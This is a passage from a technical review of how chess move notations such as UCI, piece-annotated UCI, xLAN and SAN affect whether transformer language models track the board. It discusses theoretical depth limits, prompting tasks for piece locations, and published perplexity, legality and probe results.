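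A SAN reader therefore cannot treat each move as a fixed set of changes to the board. Moves like this one might be combined into a new proof of hardness, or a fixed-depth method might handle them all. The evidence so far doesn't settle the question.

Later papers sometimes omit the qualification about notation. *M²RNN* (2026), which proposes a new recurrent architecture, lists tracking chess moves among the tasks at least as hard as S₅, without specifying how the moves are written. Walker and Lyons do specify the notation, describing their UCI benchmark as a close match to the formal problem in source-target notation.

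Wording affects difficulty outside chess too. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a story in which five people each have a coin, all dimes except one, and pairs of them trade coins. Tracking the coins is NC¹-complete. They note that a format used in Kim and Schuster's earlier test of entity tracking does not make the task NC¹-complete. The coin story would also become easier if it named the coin each person handed over, since a reader could then locate the odd coin from its last mention.

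### Worst cases and real games

The theorem rules out a fixed-depth tracker only for an idealized chess without draws, where games can have unlimited length. Under FIDE's rules, a game is drawn once each player has made 75 moves in a row without a capture or a pawn move. The sixteen pawns can make at most 96 moves in total, and there can be at most 30 captures, so every game ends within 20,000 moves. A deep enough transformer could in principle track every such game.

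Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, show that for any tracking problem with finitely many states, some transformer with 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers can handle n updates. By this formula, 33 layers are enough for 75 updates, about the average length of a game in Toshniwal and colleagues' data. Their main model has 12 layers.

The formula gives a number of layers that is always sufficient, and trained models can need fewer. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers of different depths on A₅, a set of 60 of the permutations in S₅ that is equally hard in this sense. They measured the longest sequence on which each depth reached at least 95% accuracy, and found that the depth d needed for length n was roughly

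d = 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8.

By this estimate, a 12-layer model can handle a sequence of about 55 permutations, and about five more layers would double that length. Width helps much less. In six-layer models, doubling the width added only about seven permutations.

The chess construction uses twelve moves for a single swap, so a 75-move game fits only six swaps. If the estimate for A₅ applied to chess, 12 layers would be more than enough. It may not, since a chess model has to learn how every piece moves and Merrill and Sabharwal trained on 100 million sequences. Even so, the theorem alone gives little reason to expect a 12-layer model to fail in games of ordinary length.

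Human games are also far from the worst case. Seventy-five moves across 32 pieces average between two and three moves per piece, so most pieces have a short history to trace. A six-layer transformer trained by Walker and Lyons gave the full game state correctly at more than 99.9% of the points tested in human games, which averaged about 69 moves. Their random games averaged about 328 moves, so pieces in them can have longer histories.

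If the limit does affect trained models, the effect should appear first in long games where pieces of different types keep passing through the same squares. Comparing UCI with UCI + AP on those games would test the theory better than using ordinary games, because the piece letters would remove the need for long traces without changing the positions or the number of moves.

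## How can a notation be used to ask a model where the pieces are?

To compare notations, researchers need some way to find out what a trained model has inferred about the board. Toshniwal and colleagues do this by giving the model a game that stops in the middle of a move. For example, they give it the first six moves of their running example and then one more token:

`e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`

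In UCI an ending square always follows a starting square, so if the prompt ends with f1, the model's next token is its prediction of where the piece on f1 will go. If it predicts g1, it may not have worked out that the piece is a bishop, since bishops can't move sideways. If it predicts g2, it may have missed the White pawn there. The researchers don't have to train a classifier or examine the model's activations, because the model has already learned to complete moves.

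### Where can this piece go?

The prompt f1 is an example of a task the researchers call End-Actual. They give the model the starting square of the piece the player actually moved next, and the model supplies the ending square. In this game, the player moved the bishop from f1 to b5.

A chess program can list the legal moves in any position, so the researchers can also ask about moves that nobody played. In End-Other, the prompt is the square of any piece that could legally move. If the prompt is f3, which holds a knight, the correct answers are d2, g1, h4, g5 and e5. The other three squares a knight's jump away (d4, e1 and h2) hold White's own pieces. Moving to g5 counts as correct because it is legal, even though it would lose the knight to the pawn on h6.

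Toshniwal and colleagues score the answers in three ways. Exact-move accuracy is the share of prompts for which the model's most probable token is the square the player chose, so only b5 is correct after f1. It doesn't apply to End-Other, where there is no real move to match. Legal-move accuracy, their version of the legal-move rate, accepts any legal square. R-precision looks further down the model's list of predictions. If L is the set of legal answers, R is the number of squares in L, and T is the set of the model's R most probable tokens, then

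R-precision = |T ∩ L| / R.

Suppose the model's five most probable tokens after f1 are b5, c4, d3, g2 and e2. The top token, b5, is both legal and the move played, so the model gets full marks on the first two measures. Its R-precision is 4/5, because the five tokens include g2, which is occupied, and omit a6, which is legal.

Legal-move accuracy can be fairly high without much tracking. On an empty board, a bishop on f1 can reach seven squares, and five of them are legal in this position. A model that tracked only that f1 held a bishop and picked one of the seven at random would be right 71% of the time. For the knight on f3, the same method would be right 5 times out of 8.

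### Why the prompts need starting squares

A UCI starting square always identifies the piece, as Toshniwal and colleagues note, but the SAN prompt B could refer to either of White's bishops. A model that has lost track of one bishop could still give a legal answer by moving the other.

The letters that SAN sometimes adds to tell two pieces apart don't solve this. If White's knights on b1 and f3 can both reach d2, a researcher could specify the b1 knight with Nb. But in strict SAN, only d2 can follow Nb, even though that knight can also go to a3 and c3.

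### Where is this piece?

A drawback of the ending-square tasks is that the answer depends on more than the position. A model also has to know how the piece moves, and its first choice reflects which moves players tend to prefer. It would be more direct to ask where White's knights are now.

Plain UCI gives a researcher no way to ask this. After the six moves above, the next token should be a starting square, and 13 squares hold a White piece that can move. The model will rank them by how likely a player is to move each piece, and the researcher can't restrict the answer to knights. Adding the letter N to the prompt wouldn't help, because a model trained on plain UCI has never seen that token. A researcher could prompt the model with each square in turn and guess the piece from the moves it predicts, but it might predict the same moves for a bishop as for a queen.

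Toshniwal and colleagues solve this with UCI + RAP, which adds a piece letter to each training move with probability p. When p is 15%, an average game of 75 moves would have about 11 piece letters. Whenever an N appears in training, the next token is the starting square of a knight belonging to the side to move. To predict that token well, the model has to learn where the knights are.

At test time, the researchers add a single letter after the game history as the question. The table shows the opening moves d2d4 g8f6 c2c4 in each version, with one possible random draw for RAP 15.

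| Version | Tokens in training | Tokens in the test history | To ask about Black's knights |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 | Not possible |
| UCI + RAP 15 | d2 d4 N g8 f6 c2 c4 | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 | Add N |
| UCI + RAP 100 | P d2 d4 N g8 f6 P c2 c4 | d2 d4 g8 f6 c2 c4 | Add N |
| UCI + AP | P d2 d4 N g8 f6 P c2 c4 | P d2 d4 N g8 f6 P c2 c4 | Add N |

More letters aren't always better, because a model trained with RAP 100 never sees a move without a letter in training and then has to read a whole game of such moves in the test. With very few letters, though, a model gets little practice at locating pieces. The researchers compared six values of p by how well the models predicted games, and chose 15% for their largest training set and 25% for the two smaller ones.

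UCI + AP is called an "oracle" version because the test history supplies the piece types that the other models have to work out. Its results indicate how well a model can do with that help.

The letters make two more tasks possible. In Start-Actual, the prompt is the type of piece that the player moved next. After the six moves of the running example, the prompt is B. The bishop on f1 moved, so f1 is the exact answer, but c1 also counts as legal. In Start-Other, the prompt is the type of any piece that can legally move. If the prompt is N, the correct answers are f3 and b1.

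| Task | Prompt | Exact answer | Legal answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Actual | f1 | b5 | e2, d3, c4, b5, a6 |
| End-Other | f3 | None | d2, g1, h4, g5, e5 |
| Start-Actual | B | f1 | f1, c1 |
| Start-Other | N | None | f3, b1 |

Wrong answers to the N prompt can show what kind of error the model made. A model that answers g1 has failed to track the knight's move to f3. One that answers c6 has located a Black knight on White's turn, which can happen because the letter N doesn't specify the colour.

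R-precision is especially useful here because a model that has lost track of one knight can still score perfectly on legal-move accuracy by naming the other's square. For full R-precision, its two most probable tokens must be f3 and b1. Their order doesn't matter, so preferring to move one knight over the other doesn't lower the score.

Even these tasks involve some knowledge of the rules. If the prompt is R, the only correct answer is h1. White also has a rook on a1, but the pawn on a2 and the knight on b1 block it. A model that answers a1 gets no credit, even though it has correctly located a rook.

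### What a correct answer establishes

Unlike a linear probe, a prompt tests information that the model uses, because the answer is the model's own prediction. *Baked-in State Probing* (Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea of prompting to ordinary language. Earlier work with trained classifiers had suggested that language models track the world a text describes, but tests based on the models' predictions gave different results. The paper concluded that the models either did not capture the state of that world or did not use it. It then supplied the state during training only, much as RAP does in chess, and reports that this improved both tracking and the quality of the generated text.

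In *Tracking World States with Language Models*, Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues (2025) assess board-state tracking from the legal moves that follow from a position. They, too, avoid using activations, partly because a probe fitted to one model's activations is hard to apply to another model.

However, the chess prompts cover only a small part of the board. Toshniwal and colleagues leave out pawns because their movement is so limited, and a prompt can only concern a piece that the side to move could legally play. In the running example, White has eight pieces other than pawns, and seven of them can move, so the prompts can test the contents of only 7 of the 64 squares. Pawns, empty squares and Black's pieces affect the score only when they affect what those seven pieces can do. A model could therefore get every prompt right and still have an exact-board accuracy below 100%.

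The test set is also fairly small, with 1,000 positions, each reached after 51 to 100 moves. If a model scores 90% on 1,000 questions, the margin of error from sampling alone is about two percentage points either way. The positions come from games between reasonably good players, so they don't test how a model handles strange positions.

The starting-square tasks also require a change to the training data. Only models trained with piece letters can be tested on them, and those letters give the model direct practice at locating pieces. A high score shows that a model can learn to locate pieces from occasional labels, but not that a model trained on plain UCI would have learned to do the same. Starting-square prompts can't settle that question, so a comparison that includes plain UCI can use only the ending-square tasks.

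The model might have found the knights only after reading N, so a correct answer also doesn't show that it had worked out the whole board before the question came. In the thesis *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022), Toshniwal calls this kind of tracking "implicit" because a language model doesn't necessarily keep a separate record for each entity.

There is some evidence outside chess that a language model may work out part of a state only when asked about it. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, a general-purpose language model, on texts in which a series of operations changes the contents of several boxes. Probes trained on the model's activations found no consistent record of all the boxes together, and the model seemed to work out a box's contents only after the question had named that box. A small model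 trained only on chess may work differently, but its answers to single-token prompts would look the same whether it kept a record of the whole board or worked out a piece's location when prompted. Walker and Lyons avoid this ambiguity by making their models output the full board after every move, though this means training the models on the board itself.

### The BIG-bench version

The ending-square task also works for general-purpose models, which can read UCI moves as ordinary text. Google hosts a version in BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests for language models. According to *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023), the prompt starts with an English instruction to complete the last move by filling in the destination square, followed by a game in UCI that stops after that move's starting square.

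In one example, 15 complete moves are followed by the prompt d8. Black's queen is on that square, and the legal answers are b8, b6, c7 and c8. The queen has no legal moves at the start of a game. It can reach these squares only because a pawn has left c7, a bishop has left c8 and a knight has left b8. The bishop is now on d7 and the other knight is on e7, so the queen cannot move to those squares.

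The test uses real and synthetic games, with each type grouped into short, medium and long games. It has no equivalent of the starting-square tasks, since general-purpose models haven't had RAP training. It also requires the model to follow an instruction and answer in the right format, so a low score doesn't always mean the model lost track of the board.

Feng and colleagues' scores may not mainly measure board tracking, because two general-purpose models scored higher on longer games. LLaMA-7B, which they used as a baseline, was right on 29.5% of the short real games, 39.3% of the medium ones and 53.0% of the long ones. RedPajama-Base, a similar model with about 3 billion parameters, rose from 23.2% on the short games to 51.9% on the long ones. Longer games give a model more to track, so scores that mainly reflected tracking should have fallen.

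One likely reason is that the board empties as pieces are exchanged. The remaining pieces can legally move to more squares, so a guess based on how pieces usually move is more likely to be legal. A longer game also gives the model more examples of complete moves to imitate.

Feng and colleagues made ChessGPT-Base by training the RedPajama model on chess games and text about chess. It scored 97.7% to 99.5% on the real games and 92.8% to 94.6% on the synthetic ones. Its training data also included 1.9 million chess exercises, some of which required listing all the legal moves in a position. Its scores therefore reflect training on closely related questions, whereas Toshniwal and colleagues trained their models only on games, with piece letters added in some versions.

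## How much do piece annotations improve tracking?

Piece letters improve tracking a lot when a model trains on few games, but much less when it trains on many. Most of the evidence comes from Toshniwal and colleagues, who trained the same kind of model on the same games in UCI, UCI + RAP and UCI + AP. With 15,000 training games, adding letters to a quarter of the moves raised the share of legal ending squares from 74.0% to 88.4%. With 200,000 games, plain UCI reached 97.7%, leaving little room for improvement.

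### The same games in three versions

The games come from Millionbase, a free collection of about 2.9 million games. Toshniwal and colleagues removed duplicates and any game shorter than 10 moves or longer than 150, then picked 200,000 of the rest at random for training (about 15 million moves). From these they also made smaller sets of 50,000 games (about 3.7 million moves) and 15,000 games (about 1.1 million moves).

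The main models all use the design of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer transformer from OpenAI. The researchers trained each model from scratch, so everything it learned about chess came from the game records. Training went through the games at most ten times and stopped early if predictions on a separate validation set started to get worse.

For UCI + RAP, the researchers added piece letters to 25% of the moves in the two smaller training sets and 15% in the largest, because models trained at those rates best predicted validation games without letters. With 15,000 games, even adding letters to 50% of the moves gave better predictions than adding none. At 100%, the predictions were so poor that the researchers left that result off their graph. A lower rate may have worked best for the largest set because its moves alone already gave the model more practice at locating pieces.

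Testing a RAP model on games without piece letters requires a correction. In training, a letter often came before a starting square, so a model trained at a rate of 25% would assign about a quarter of its probability to letters before every move. The researchers set those probabilities to zero and rescaled the rest. Without this correction, the model's perplexity, the measure in the next table, would be about a third too high.

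### Predicting the next move

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a game of N moves it is

exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(mᵢ | m₁, …, mᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely moves, so lower is better. Toshniwal and colleagues count each move as one unit, however many tokens it takes, so that perplexities can be compared across notations.

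| Training games | UCI | UCI + RAP | UCI + AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 23.6 | 15.9 | 16.2 |
| 50,000 | 11.6 | 10.4 | 10.0 |
| 200,000 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 7.2 |

According to Maag and Schmid, a chess position has about 30 legal moves on average, so a perplexity of 23.6 is only slightly better than choosing a legal move at random.

The RAP gains can be compared with the effect of training on more games. A plain UCI model would need roughly 29,000 games to reach 15.9, based on interpolation between the UCI results on logarithmic scales. Adding piece letters to a quarter of the moves therefore helped about as much as doubling the smallest training set. At 50,000 games, the letters helped about as much as training on 45% more games.

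The RAP gains are more surprising than the AP gains because the RAP models were tested on games without piece letters. Training with the letters improved their tracking even when the letters were absent.

The differences at 200,000 games are small but probably not due to the choice of test games, since the test set has about 1.1 million moves. They don't show that the models track the board better, because a model can also lower its perplexity by predicting players' preferences more accurately.

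### Finding legal squares

The prompts that stop partway through a move separate tracking from preference somewhat better. This table gives the percentage of the 1,000 test prompts for which the model's first choice was legal. "Played" means the prompt specifies the piece (or type of piece) that the player actually moved next, and "other" means it specifies a different one that could legally move.

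| Training games | Notation | Ending square, played | Ending square, other | Starting square, played | Starting square, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | UCI | 74.0 | 65.5 | – | – |
| | UCI + RAP | 88.4 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 89.3 |
| | UCI + AP | 87.0 | 78.8 | 99.2 | 98.8 |
| 50,000 | UCI | 92.9 | 85.8 | – | – |
| | UCI + RAP | 94.9 | 87.9 | 98.2 | 98.6 |
| | UCI + AP | 94.7 | 88.3 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
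| 200,000 | UCI | 97.7 | 91.9 | – | – |
| | UCI + RAP | 97.0 | 93.1 | 100.0 | 99.6 |
| | UCI + AP | 98.2 | 95.2 | 99.9 | 99.7 |

The starting-square results show that pieces are harder to locate without letters in the history. With 15,000 training games, the UCI + AP model was right on 99.2% of "played" prompts and the RAP model on 91.3%. With 200,000 games, the RAP model made no mistakes on these 1,000 prompts, so the letters in the history no longer gave the AP model any advantage on this task.

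Locating a legal piece is different from predicting which piece the player chose. In the "played" prompts, a program that picked at random from the legal starting squares would match the player 86.0% of the time, because there is often only one legal square. The RAP model matched the player 78.8% of the time after 15,000 games and 91.8% after 200,000. For ending squares, a random legal pick would match only 19.6% of the time. After 200,000 games, UCI matched 52.0% of the time, RAP 54.7% and AP 56.7%.

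### Which mistakes the letters remove

This table counts the illegal ending squares by cause in 1,000 "played" prompts, with the counts for "other" prompts in parentheses. Toshniwal and colleagues call the "wrong for the piece" category a syntax error. The "blocked" category includes landing on a piece of the same colour.

| Training games | Notation | Wrong for the piece | Blocked | King left in check |
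|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | UCI | 168 (173) | 48 (90) | 40 (80) |
| | UCI + RAP | 20 (17) | 58 (96) | 38 (81) |
| | UCI + AP | 1 (3) | 99 (126) | 29 (81) |
| 50,000 | UCI | 16 (15) | 30 (54) | 25 (72) |
| | UCI + RAP | 3 (7) | 30 (56) | 18 (55) |
| | UCI + AP | 0 (3) | 36 (59) | 17 (53) |
| 200,000 | UCI | 1 (4) | 10 (26) | 12 (49) |
| | UCI + RAP | 0 (3) | 19 (29) | 11 (36) |
| | UCI + AP | 0 (3) | 13 (13) | 5 (31) |

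As expected from the analysis of the notations, the piece letters mainly prevent mistakes about the type of piece. With 15,000 games, these mistakes fell from 168 under UCI to 20 under RAP and 1 under AP. The AP result is almost automatic because the prompt already includes the piece type, with the letter B immediately before f1. The RAP result is better evidence of tracking because neither the history nor the prompt contains a piece letter.

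Blocked moves rose instead, from 48 to 58 to 99. This may not mean that the letters made the models worse at noticing obstacles, because each prompt gets one answer and each wrong answer goes into only one category. If a model treats the bishop on f1 as a knight and moves it to g3, the answer counts as wrong for the piece, and the test doesn't show whether the model tracked the pawn on g2. If letters teach the model that the piece is a bishop, it may try to move it through the pawn, which counts as a blocked move.

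To correct for this, one can divide the blocked moves by the number of answers that were at least possible for the piece. This gives:

- **UCI:** 48 of 828, or 5.8%
- **UCI + RAP:** 58 of 980, or 5.9%
- **UCI + AP:** 99 of 998, or 9.9%

The correction accounts for the whole increase under RAP but not for the increase under AP. The answers that AP rescued may have been harder than average, since the pieces that are difficult to identify are mostly bishops, rooks and queens, which other pieces can block, although RAP rescued nearly as many answers without a higher rate of blocked moves. A model that can always read the piece type may also learn less about the rest of the board from a small training set. The excess could also be chance variation in one training run, since the AP model's rate was much closer to the UCI model's at 50,000 games (3.6% against 3.0%).

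Training on more games reduces every kind of error, but at different rates. Between 15,000 and 200,000 games, the plain UCI model's mistakes about piece type in the "played" prompts fell from 168 to 1, while its blocked moves fell from 48 to 10. The piece letters lose their advantage largely because, by 200,000 games, the UCI model has nearly stopped making the mistakes they prevent.

### Errors about check

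Moves that left the king in check are the most common remaining error for the largest UCI model. In the "played" prompts, 8 of the 12 such errors occurred when the king was already in check, although these positions made up about 5% of the cases. The model had most trouble when it had to answer a check with a piece other than the king, failing in 7 of 26 "played" cases and 16 of 33 "other" cases. Pins matter when the king is not in check and another piece moves, and the model made no such errors in the 835 "played" cases of this kind.

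SAN's plus signs in the history might prevent some of these errors, but Toshniwal and colleagues trained no SAN models to test this.

Piece letters could still help indirectly. Whether White's king can safely move to f3 may depend on whether the Black piece on g5 is a knight, and the letters make that piece easier to identify. In the "other" prompts at 200,000 games, there were 49 errors about check under UCI, 36 under RAP and 31 under AP.

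### Are the differences at 200,000 games real?

For a score p on n prompts, the standard error from sampling is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

A score of 97.7% on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 0.9 points either way. The standard error of a difference between two scores is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors.

| Change from plain UCI | Difference in points | Standard error |
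|---|---|---|
| 15,000 games, RAP, played | +14.4 | 1.7 |
| 200,000 games, RAP, played | −0.7 | 0.7 |
| 200,000 games, AP, played | +0.5 | 0.6 |
| 200,000 games, RAP, other | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 200,000 games, AP, other | +3.3 | 1.1 |

The gain at 15,000 games is far too large to be due to chance. At 200,000 games, only the AP result on "other" prompts stands out from sampling noise, at three standard errors. It makes sense that the letters would help most there, because when the prompt is a piece that no sensible player would move, the model can't rely on common patterns of play and has to track the position.

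These calculations treat the scores as independent. The models answered the same prompts, so if they tend to fail on the same ones, the true standard errors are smaller. The calculations also ignore differences between training runs. A model's score would change somewhat if it were retrained with different random starting values or, for RAP, with the letters on different moves. Toshniwal and colleagues report one score for each setup, with no measure of this variation. A three-point gain is probably real, but a half-point difference in either direction is weak evidence of a real effect.

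### More layers or less history

If piece letters help because the model doesn't have to trace a piece through many earlier moves, extra layers might give a UCI model some of the same benefit. Toshniwal and colleagues also trained a 16-layer UCI model as wide as their 12-layer one, and a wider 24-layer model. After training on 200,000 games, these models scored 94.7% and 94.6% on ending squares for "other" prompts, compared with 91.9% for the 12-layer UCI model and 95.2% for the 12-layer AP model. The larger models also have more parameters, so their gains may not come from depth specifically.

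With little training data, adding layers did not make up for the lack of piece letters. After 15,000 games, the "played" score fell from 74.0% with 12 layers to 72.3% with 16 and 67.8% with 24. A larger model can compute more but is also more likely to overfit a small set of games.

Restricting access to the history lowered accuracy, as one would expect if models look back for earlier moves. The researchers trained a UCI model whose layers could each attend to only the last 50 tokens, or 25 moves. It scored 69.5% on "played" prompts with 15,000 training games and 86.0% with 50,000, compared with 74.0% and 92.9% for the ordinary model. The restricted model could still get some information about older moves, because one layer can pass information forward for the next to use.

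The published scores for the 50-token model at 200,000 games are doubtful because all five are identical to those of the Performer, a transformer that approximates attention to save computation. The Performer's scores match its own error counts, so the copied row is probably the 50-token model's.

The Performer had particular trouble with piece types. At 50,000 games, it made 41 moves that were wrong for the piece, compared with 16 for the ordinary UCI model. Toshniwal and colleagues suggest that its approximate attention may make it harder to find the earlier moves that reveal the type. Training it, or the 50-token model, on annotated games would test directly whether the gap closes, but their published comparison includes only plain UCI for both.

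RAP had mixed effects on an LSTM, a traditional recurrent network. With 15,000 training games, RAP lowered the LSTM's score on "played" prompts from 60.2% to 59.5%, while the transformer gained 14.4 points. With 50,000 games, RAP raised the LSTM's score from 73.8% to 77.5%, but with 200,000 it lowered the score from 93.4% to 92.8%. The LSTM apparently needed more data before it could use letters that would be missing at test time. It also did worse than the full transformer at every training size, even though the theoretical limit on fixed-depth tracking doesn't apply to it.

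### Does the letter have to be in the text?

RAP adds facts to the training games and gives the model practice at answering the question "where is a knight?", and either could help. A later experiment outside chess partly separates these two effects. In *Baked-in State Probing*, Toshniwal and colleagues trained a language model on instructions for pouring and mixing coloured liquids in beakers. In one version, they placed a description of the beakers' contents before a random share of the sentences the model had to predict, much as RAP places letters before moves. In another, they trained the model to produce the description as a separate task, so the description never came before a sentence it had to predict.

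The randomly annotated version and the separate-task version both tracked the beakers' contents better than the original model. Using the original model's activations, a linear classifier correctly named the contents of all the beakers in 7.6% of cases. When the researchers prompted the new models for the contents, the randomly annotated version was right in 49.3% of cases and the separate-task version in 57.8%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the classifier and the prompts are different methods.

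In a second test, the researchers used the same method for every model, checking in 100 cases whether the sentence a model ranked highest was an instruction that could be carried out. The original model succeeded in 48 cases, which is close to chance. Random annotation raised this to 74, and the separate task raised it to 70. So practice at naming the state was enough for most of the benefit, even when the state never appeared in the text before the next sentence. RAP may work in much the same way in chess, but nobody has trained the equivalent separate-task model on chess games.

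### The Zurich project

Maag and Schmid, students at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, also put a piece letter on every move in their notation, xLAN. Their models read each move as exactly three tokens: the piece, its starting square and its ending square. Like UCI + AP, xLAN records castling as only the king's move and doesn't mark captures or checks.

Their notation, xLAN, differs from UCI + AP in how it writes promotions. When a pawn moves from e7 to e8 and becomes a queen, the move is Qe7e8 in xLAN and Pe7e8q in UCI + AP. The letter in xLAN always gives the piece that now stands on the ending square, so a reader doesn't need the special rule for promotions. But a pawn's square can then be a correct answer to a prompt for a rook's starting square. In one of their test positions, White has a rook on d7 and a pawn on b7 that can promote. The model found d7 but missed b7, which is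 also correct because the pawn could become a rook.

The project trained models with the GPT-2 small design on games from Lichess, a free chess website. It compared training sets of about 19,000, 71,000, 345,000 and 1 million games, and also varied the number of passes through the data and whether each game began with a special marker. Every chess model used xLAN, so the project provides no evidence about whether the piece letters helped.

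The study compared notations only in Connect 4, a game in which players drop discs into seven columns. The short notation gives just the column, such as f, and the long notation adds the row, as in f1. After five passes through 10,000 random games, models predicted a legal next move 90% of the time with the short notation and 54% with the long one. With a million games, models reached 100% with both notations.

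This isn't a fair test of tracking, because any column that isn't full is a legal answer in the short notation, while the long notation also requires the model to give the right height. Maag and Schmid had chosen xLAN because an early evaluation seemed to favour the long notation, but repeating the evaluation did not confirm that result.

The chess results do measure legality. In one test, a model played 100 games against itself, stopping each game when it made an error or reached 80 moves. The best model, trained on a million games with the opening marker, averaged up to 50 correct moves. In 20% of games, it reached 80 moves without error or came to a proper end sooner. Even a low error rate per move greatly reduces this percentage, since a model whose moves were each legal 98% of the time would finish 80 moves without error in only about 20% of games.

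Without the opening marker, 71% of the million-game model's games ended in a badly formed move, often at the very start. With it, 6% did. Games then lasted long enough for other errors to occur, so the share ending in a blocked move rose from 15% to 27%, and the share ending in a move that broke the rules about check or castling rose from 11% to 45%. Only 2% ended in a move that type of piece can't make, which fits the finding that piece letters nearly eliminate this mistake.

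Self-play doesn't always test tracking, though. Maag and Schmid trained another model on 200 games expanded to include every legal alternative at each move, which produced about 270,000 sequences. It completed 80 moves without error in 90% of its games, but all of those games were copies of training sequences. On 67 difficult positions chosen by hand, it found a legal move in only 20% to 35%, compared with 89% for the model trained on a million ordinary games.

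Another set of prompts is closer to the tasks of Toshniwal and colleagues. The model receives a piece letter, or a letter and a starting square, and must rank every correct square above every wrong one. These prompts do test tracking, but the positions were again hand-picked and a single misplaced square counts as failure. Maag, Schmid and two colleagues summarize the same measures and results in a short abstract for SwissText 2024, a Swiss conference on language technology. They do not compare notations there either.

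### CHSM8

A more recent encoding keeps the same information but drops the order. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) describes a chess transformer with 210 million parameters that plays in a style the user requests in ordinary language. It represents each move as one unit with fields for the start square, end square, piece type and promotion. The model looks up a list of numbers for each field and adds the lists together, so the bishop's move to b5 takes one place in the sequence instead of three.

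Badanin chose this design partly because whole-move tokens hide which moves share a square or a type of piece, and partly to keep the vocabulary small. Giving every combination of fields its own token would take 122,880 tokens, and their parameters would outnumber those in the rest of the model.

The model also predicts the four fields at the same time. To choose a move, a chess program lists the legal ones, adds up the log-probabilities of each move's fields, and picks the highest total:

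log p(start) + log p(end) + log p(piece) + log p(promotion).

Because the model predicts the starting and ending squares separately, its predicted ending square can't depend on a particular starting square. A researcher also can't give it f1 and check where it predicts that piece will go, which is possible with UCI.

| | UCI + AP | xLAN | CHSM8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop from f1 to b5 | Three tokens: B, f1, b5 | Three tokens: B, f1, b5 | One unit with fields for B, f1 and b5 |
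| Pawn on e7 becomes a queen on e8 | P, e7, e8, q | Q, e7, e8 | One unit with fields for P, e7, e8 and queen |
| Test of legality | Yes | Yes | No, a program removes illegal moves |
| Prompts for a piece's location or destination | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same chess games without piece letters | Yes | No | No |

Badanin states that the evaluation does not measure legality. Every move CHSM8 plays is legal because the chess program considers only legal moves, so the model could lose track of a piece without ever making an illegal move.

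In one training experiment, Badanin supplied part of the board information by filtering out certain impossible options, such as starting squares that held none of the player's own pieces. The model never learned to rule these out itself, and its validation loss without the filter was 6.43, compared with 3.34 for a model trained normally. Leaving the options available but penalizing the model for giving them probability lowered the loss only from 3.3389 to 3.3352. Each figure comes from a single run. Evidently, a model that always has help in training can do worse when that help is removed, as also happened to the RAP models trained with a piece letter on every move.

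CHSM8 won 151 games, lost 12 and drew 37 against a smaller model trained on UCI text. This is weak evidence about notation, because the models differ in size and Badanin notes that the UCI model's training data is undocumented. Both models also played only legal moves, so we can't tell from the match which one tracked the board better.

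## What do character-level models of algebraic game records learn?

The experiments with piece letters did not test SAN, the notation used in most chess records. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on SAN records, one character at a time. More than 99% of the models' moves were legal, and linear probes on their activations classified more than 99% of squares correctly. Karvonen did not train a UCI model on the same games, so the results don't show whether a model would track the board better with another notation.

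### From moves to characters

The project grew out of work on Othello, a board game in which players turn over each other's discs. Earlier researchers had trained a language model on randomly generated Othello games and recovered the board from its activations, but the same methods worked poorly on a model trained on games between people. Karvonen suspected that the second model's data set, with only 132,921 games, was too small. Far more chess games were available, and Karvonen downloaded 16 million of them from Lichess.

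The smaller model has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million. Their vocabulary is the 32 characters that PGN moves require, and they can take in up to 1,023 characters, or about 184 moves. The games contain 6.5 billion characters, and the training settings imply that each model went through them about nine times. Training included no description of the board or the rules.

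Karvonen leaves out the space after each move number, so the running example becomes the 31-character string `1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.d4 h6 4.Bb5`. Fourteen of these characters are spaces, full stops and move-number digits, and the model can predict most of them without knowing the position. The exceptions are the spaces, because each one follows a move and means that the move does not give check.

The remaining characters split each move into several smaller choices. After the last full stop in the example, eleven characters can begin a legal move: a, b, c, d, g and h for pawn moves, and N, B, R, Q and K for the other pieces. The model should avoid e because a Black pawn blocks White's e-pawn, f because White's knight blocks the f-pawn, and O because the bishop on f1 prevents castling.

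If the model writes B, it has committed to moving a bishop, but not to a square or to one of the two bishops. If it then writes d, the choice of bishop stays open until the last character, because Bd2 moves the one on c1 and Bd3 moves the one on f1.

### Reading the board at the full stop

This makes it unclear what a probe should find in the middle of a move. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied the 8-layer model further in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They note that there is no clear true board at, for example, the f in Nf3, and that linear probes find little information about the board at some characters. As in Karvonen's earlier work, they read the activations at the full stop after each move number, when all earlier moves are complete and White is about to move.

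Karvonen fitted a separate linear probe for each square and layer, using that layer's 512 activations. Each probe predicts which of the usual 13 possible contents its square has, but it labels pieces "mine" or "yours" instead of White or Black. A piece is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move, so Black's knight on c6 is "yours" on White's turn and "mine" on Black's.

The labels matter because linear probes for White and Black did not work. A piece is White's if it is "mine" on White's turn or "yours" on Black's, and a weighted sum of the piece's label and whose turn it is can't express that rule. Karvonen therefore fitted one group of 64 probes to White's turns and another to Black's. In an earlier write-up, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen guesses that the model learns a single procedure for choosing both players' moves.

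Karvonen fitted the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000, none of which were in the model's training data. The last column of the table gives the best result from probes on a network of the same design with random, untrained weights.

| Model | Legal moves | Squares correct | Best layer | Squares correct, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 99.6% | 99.1% | 6 | 75.0% |
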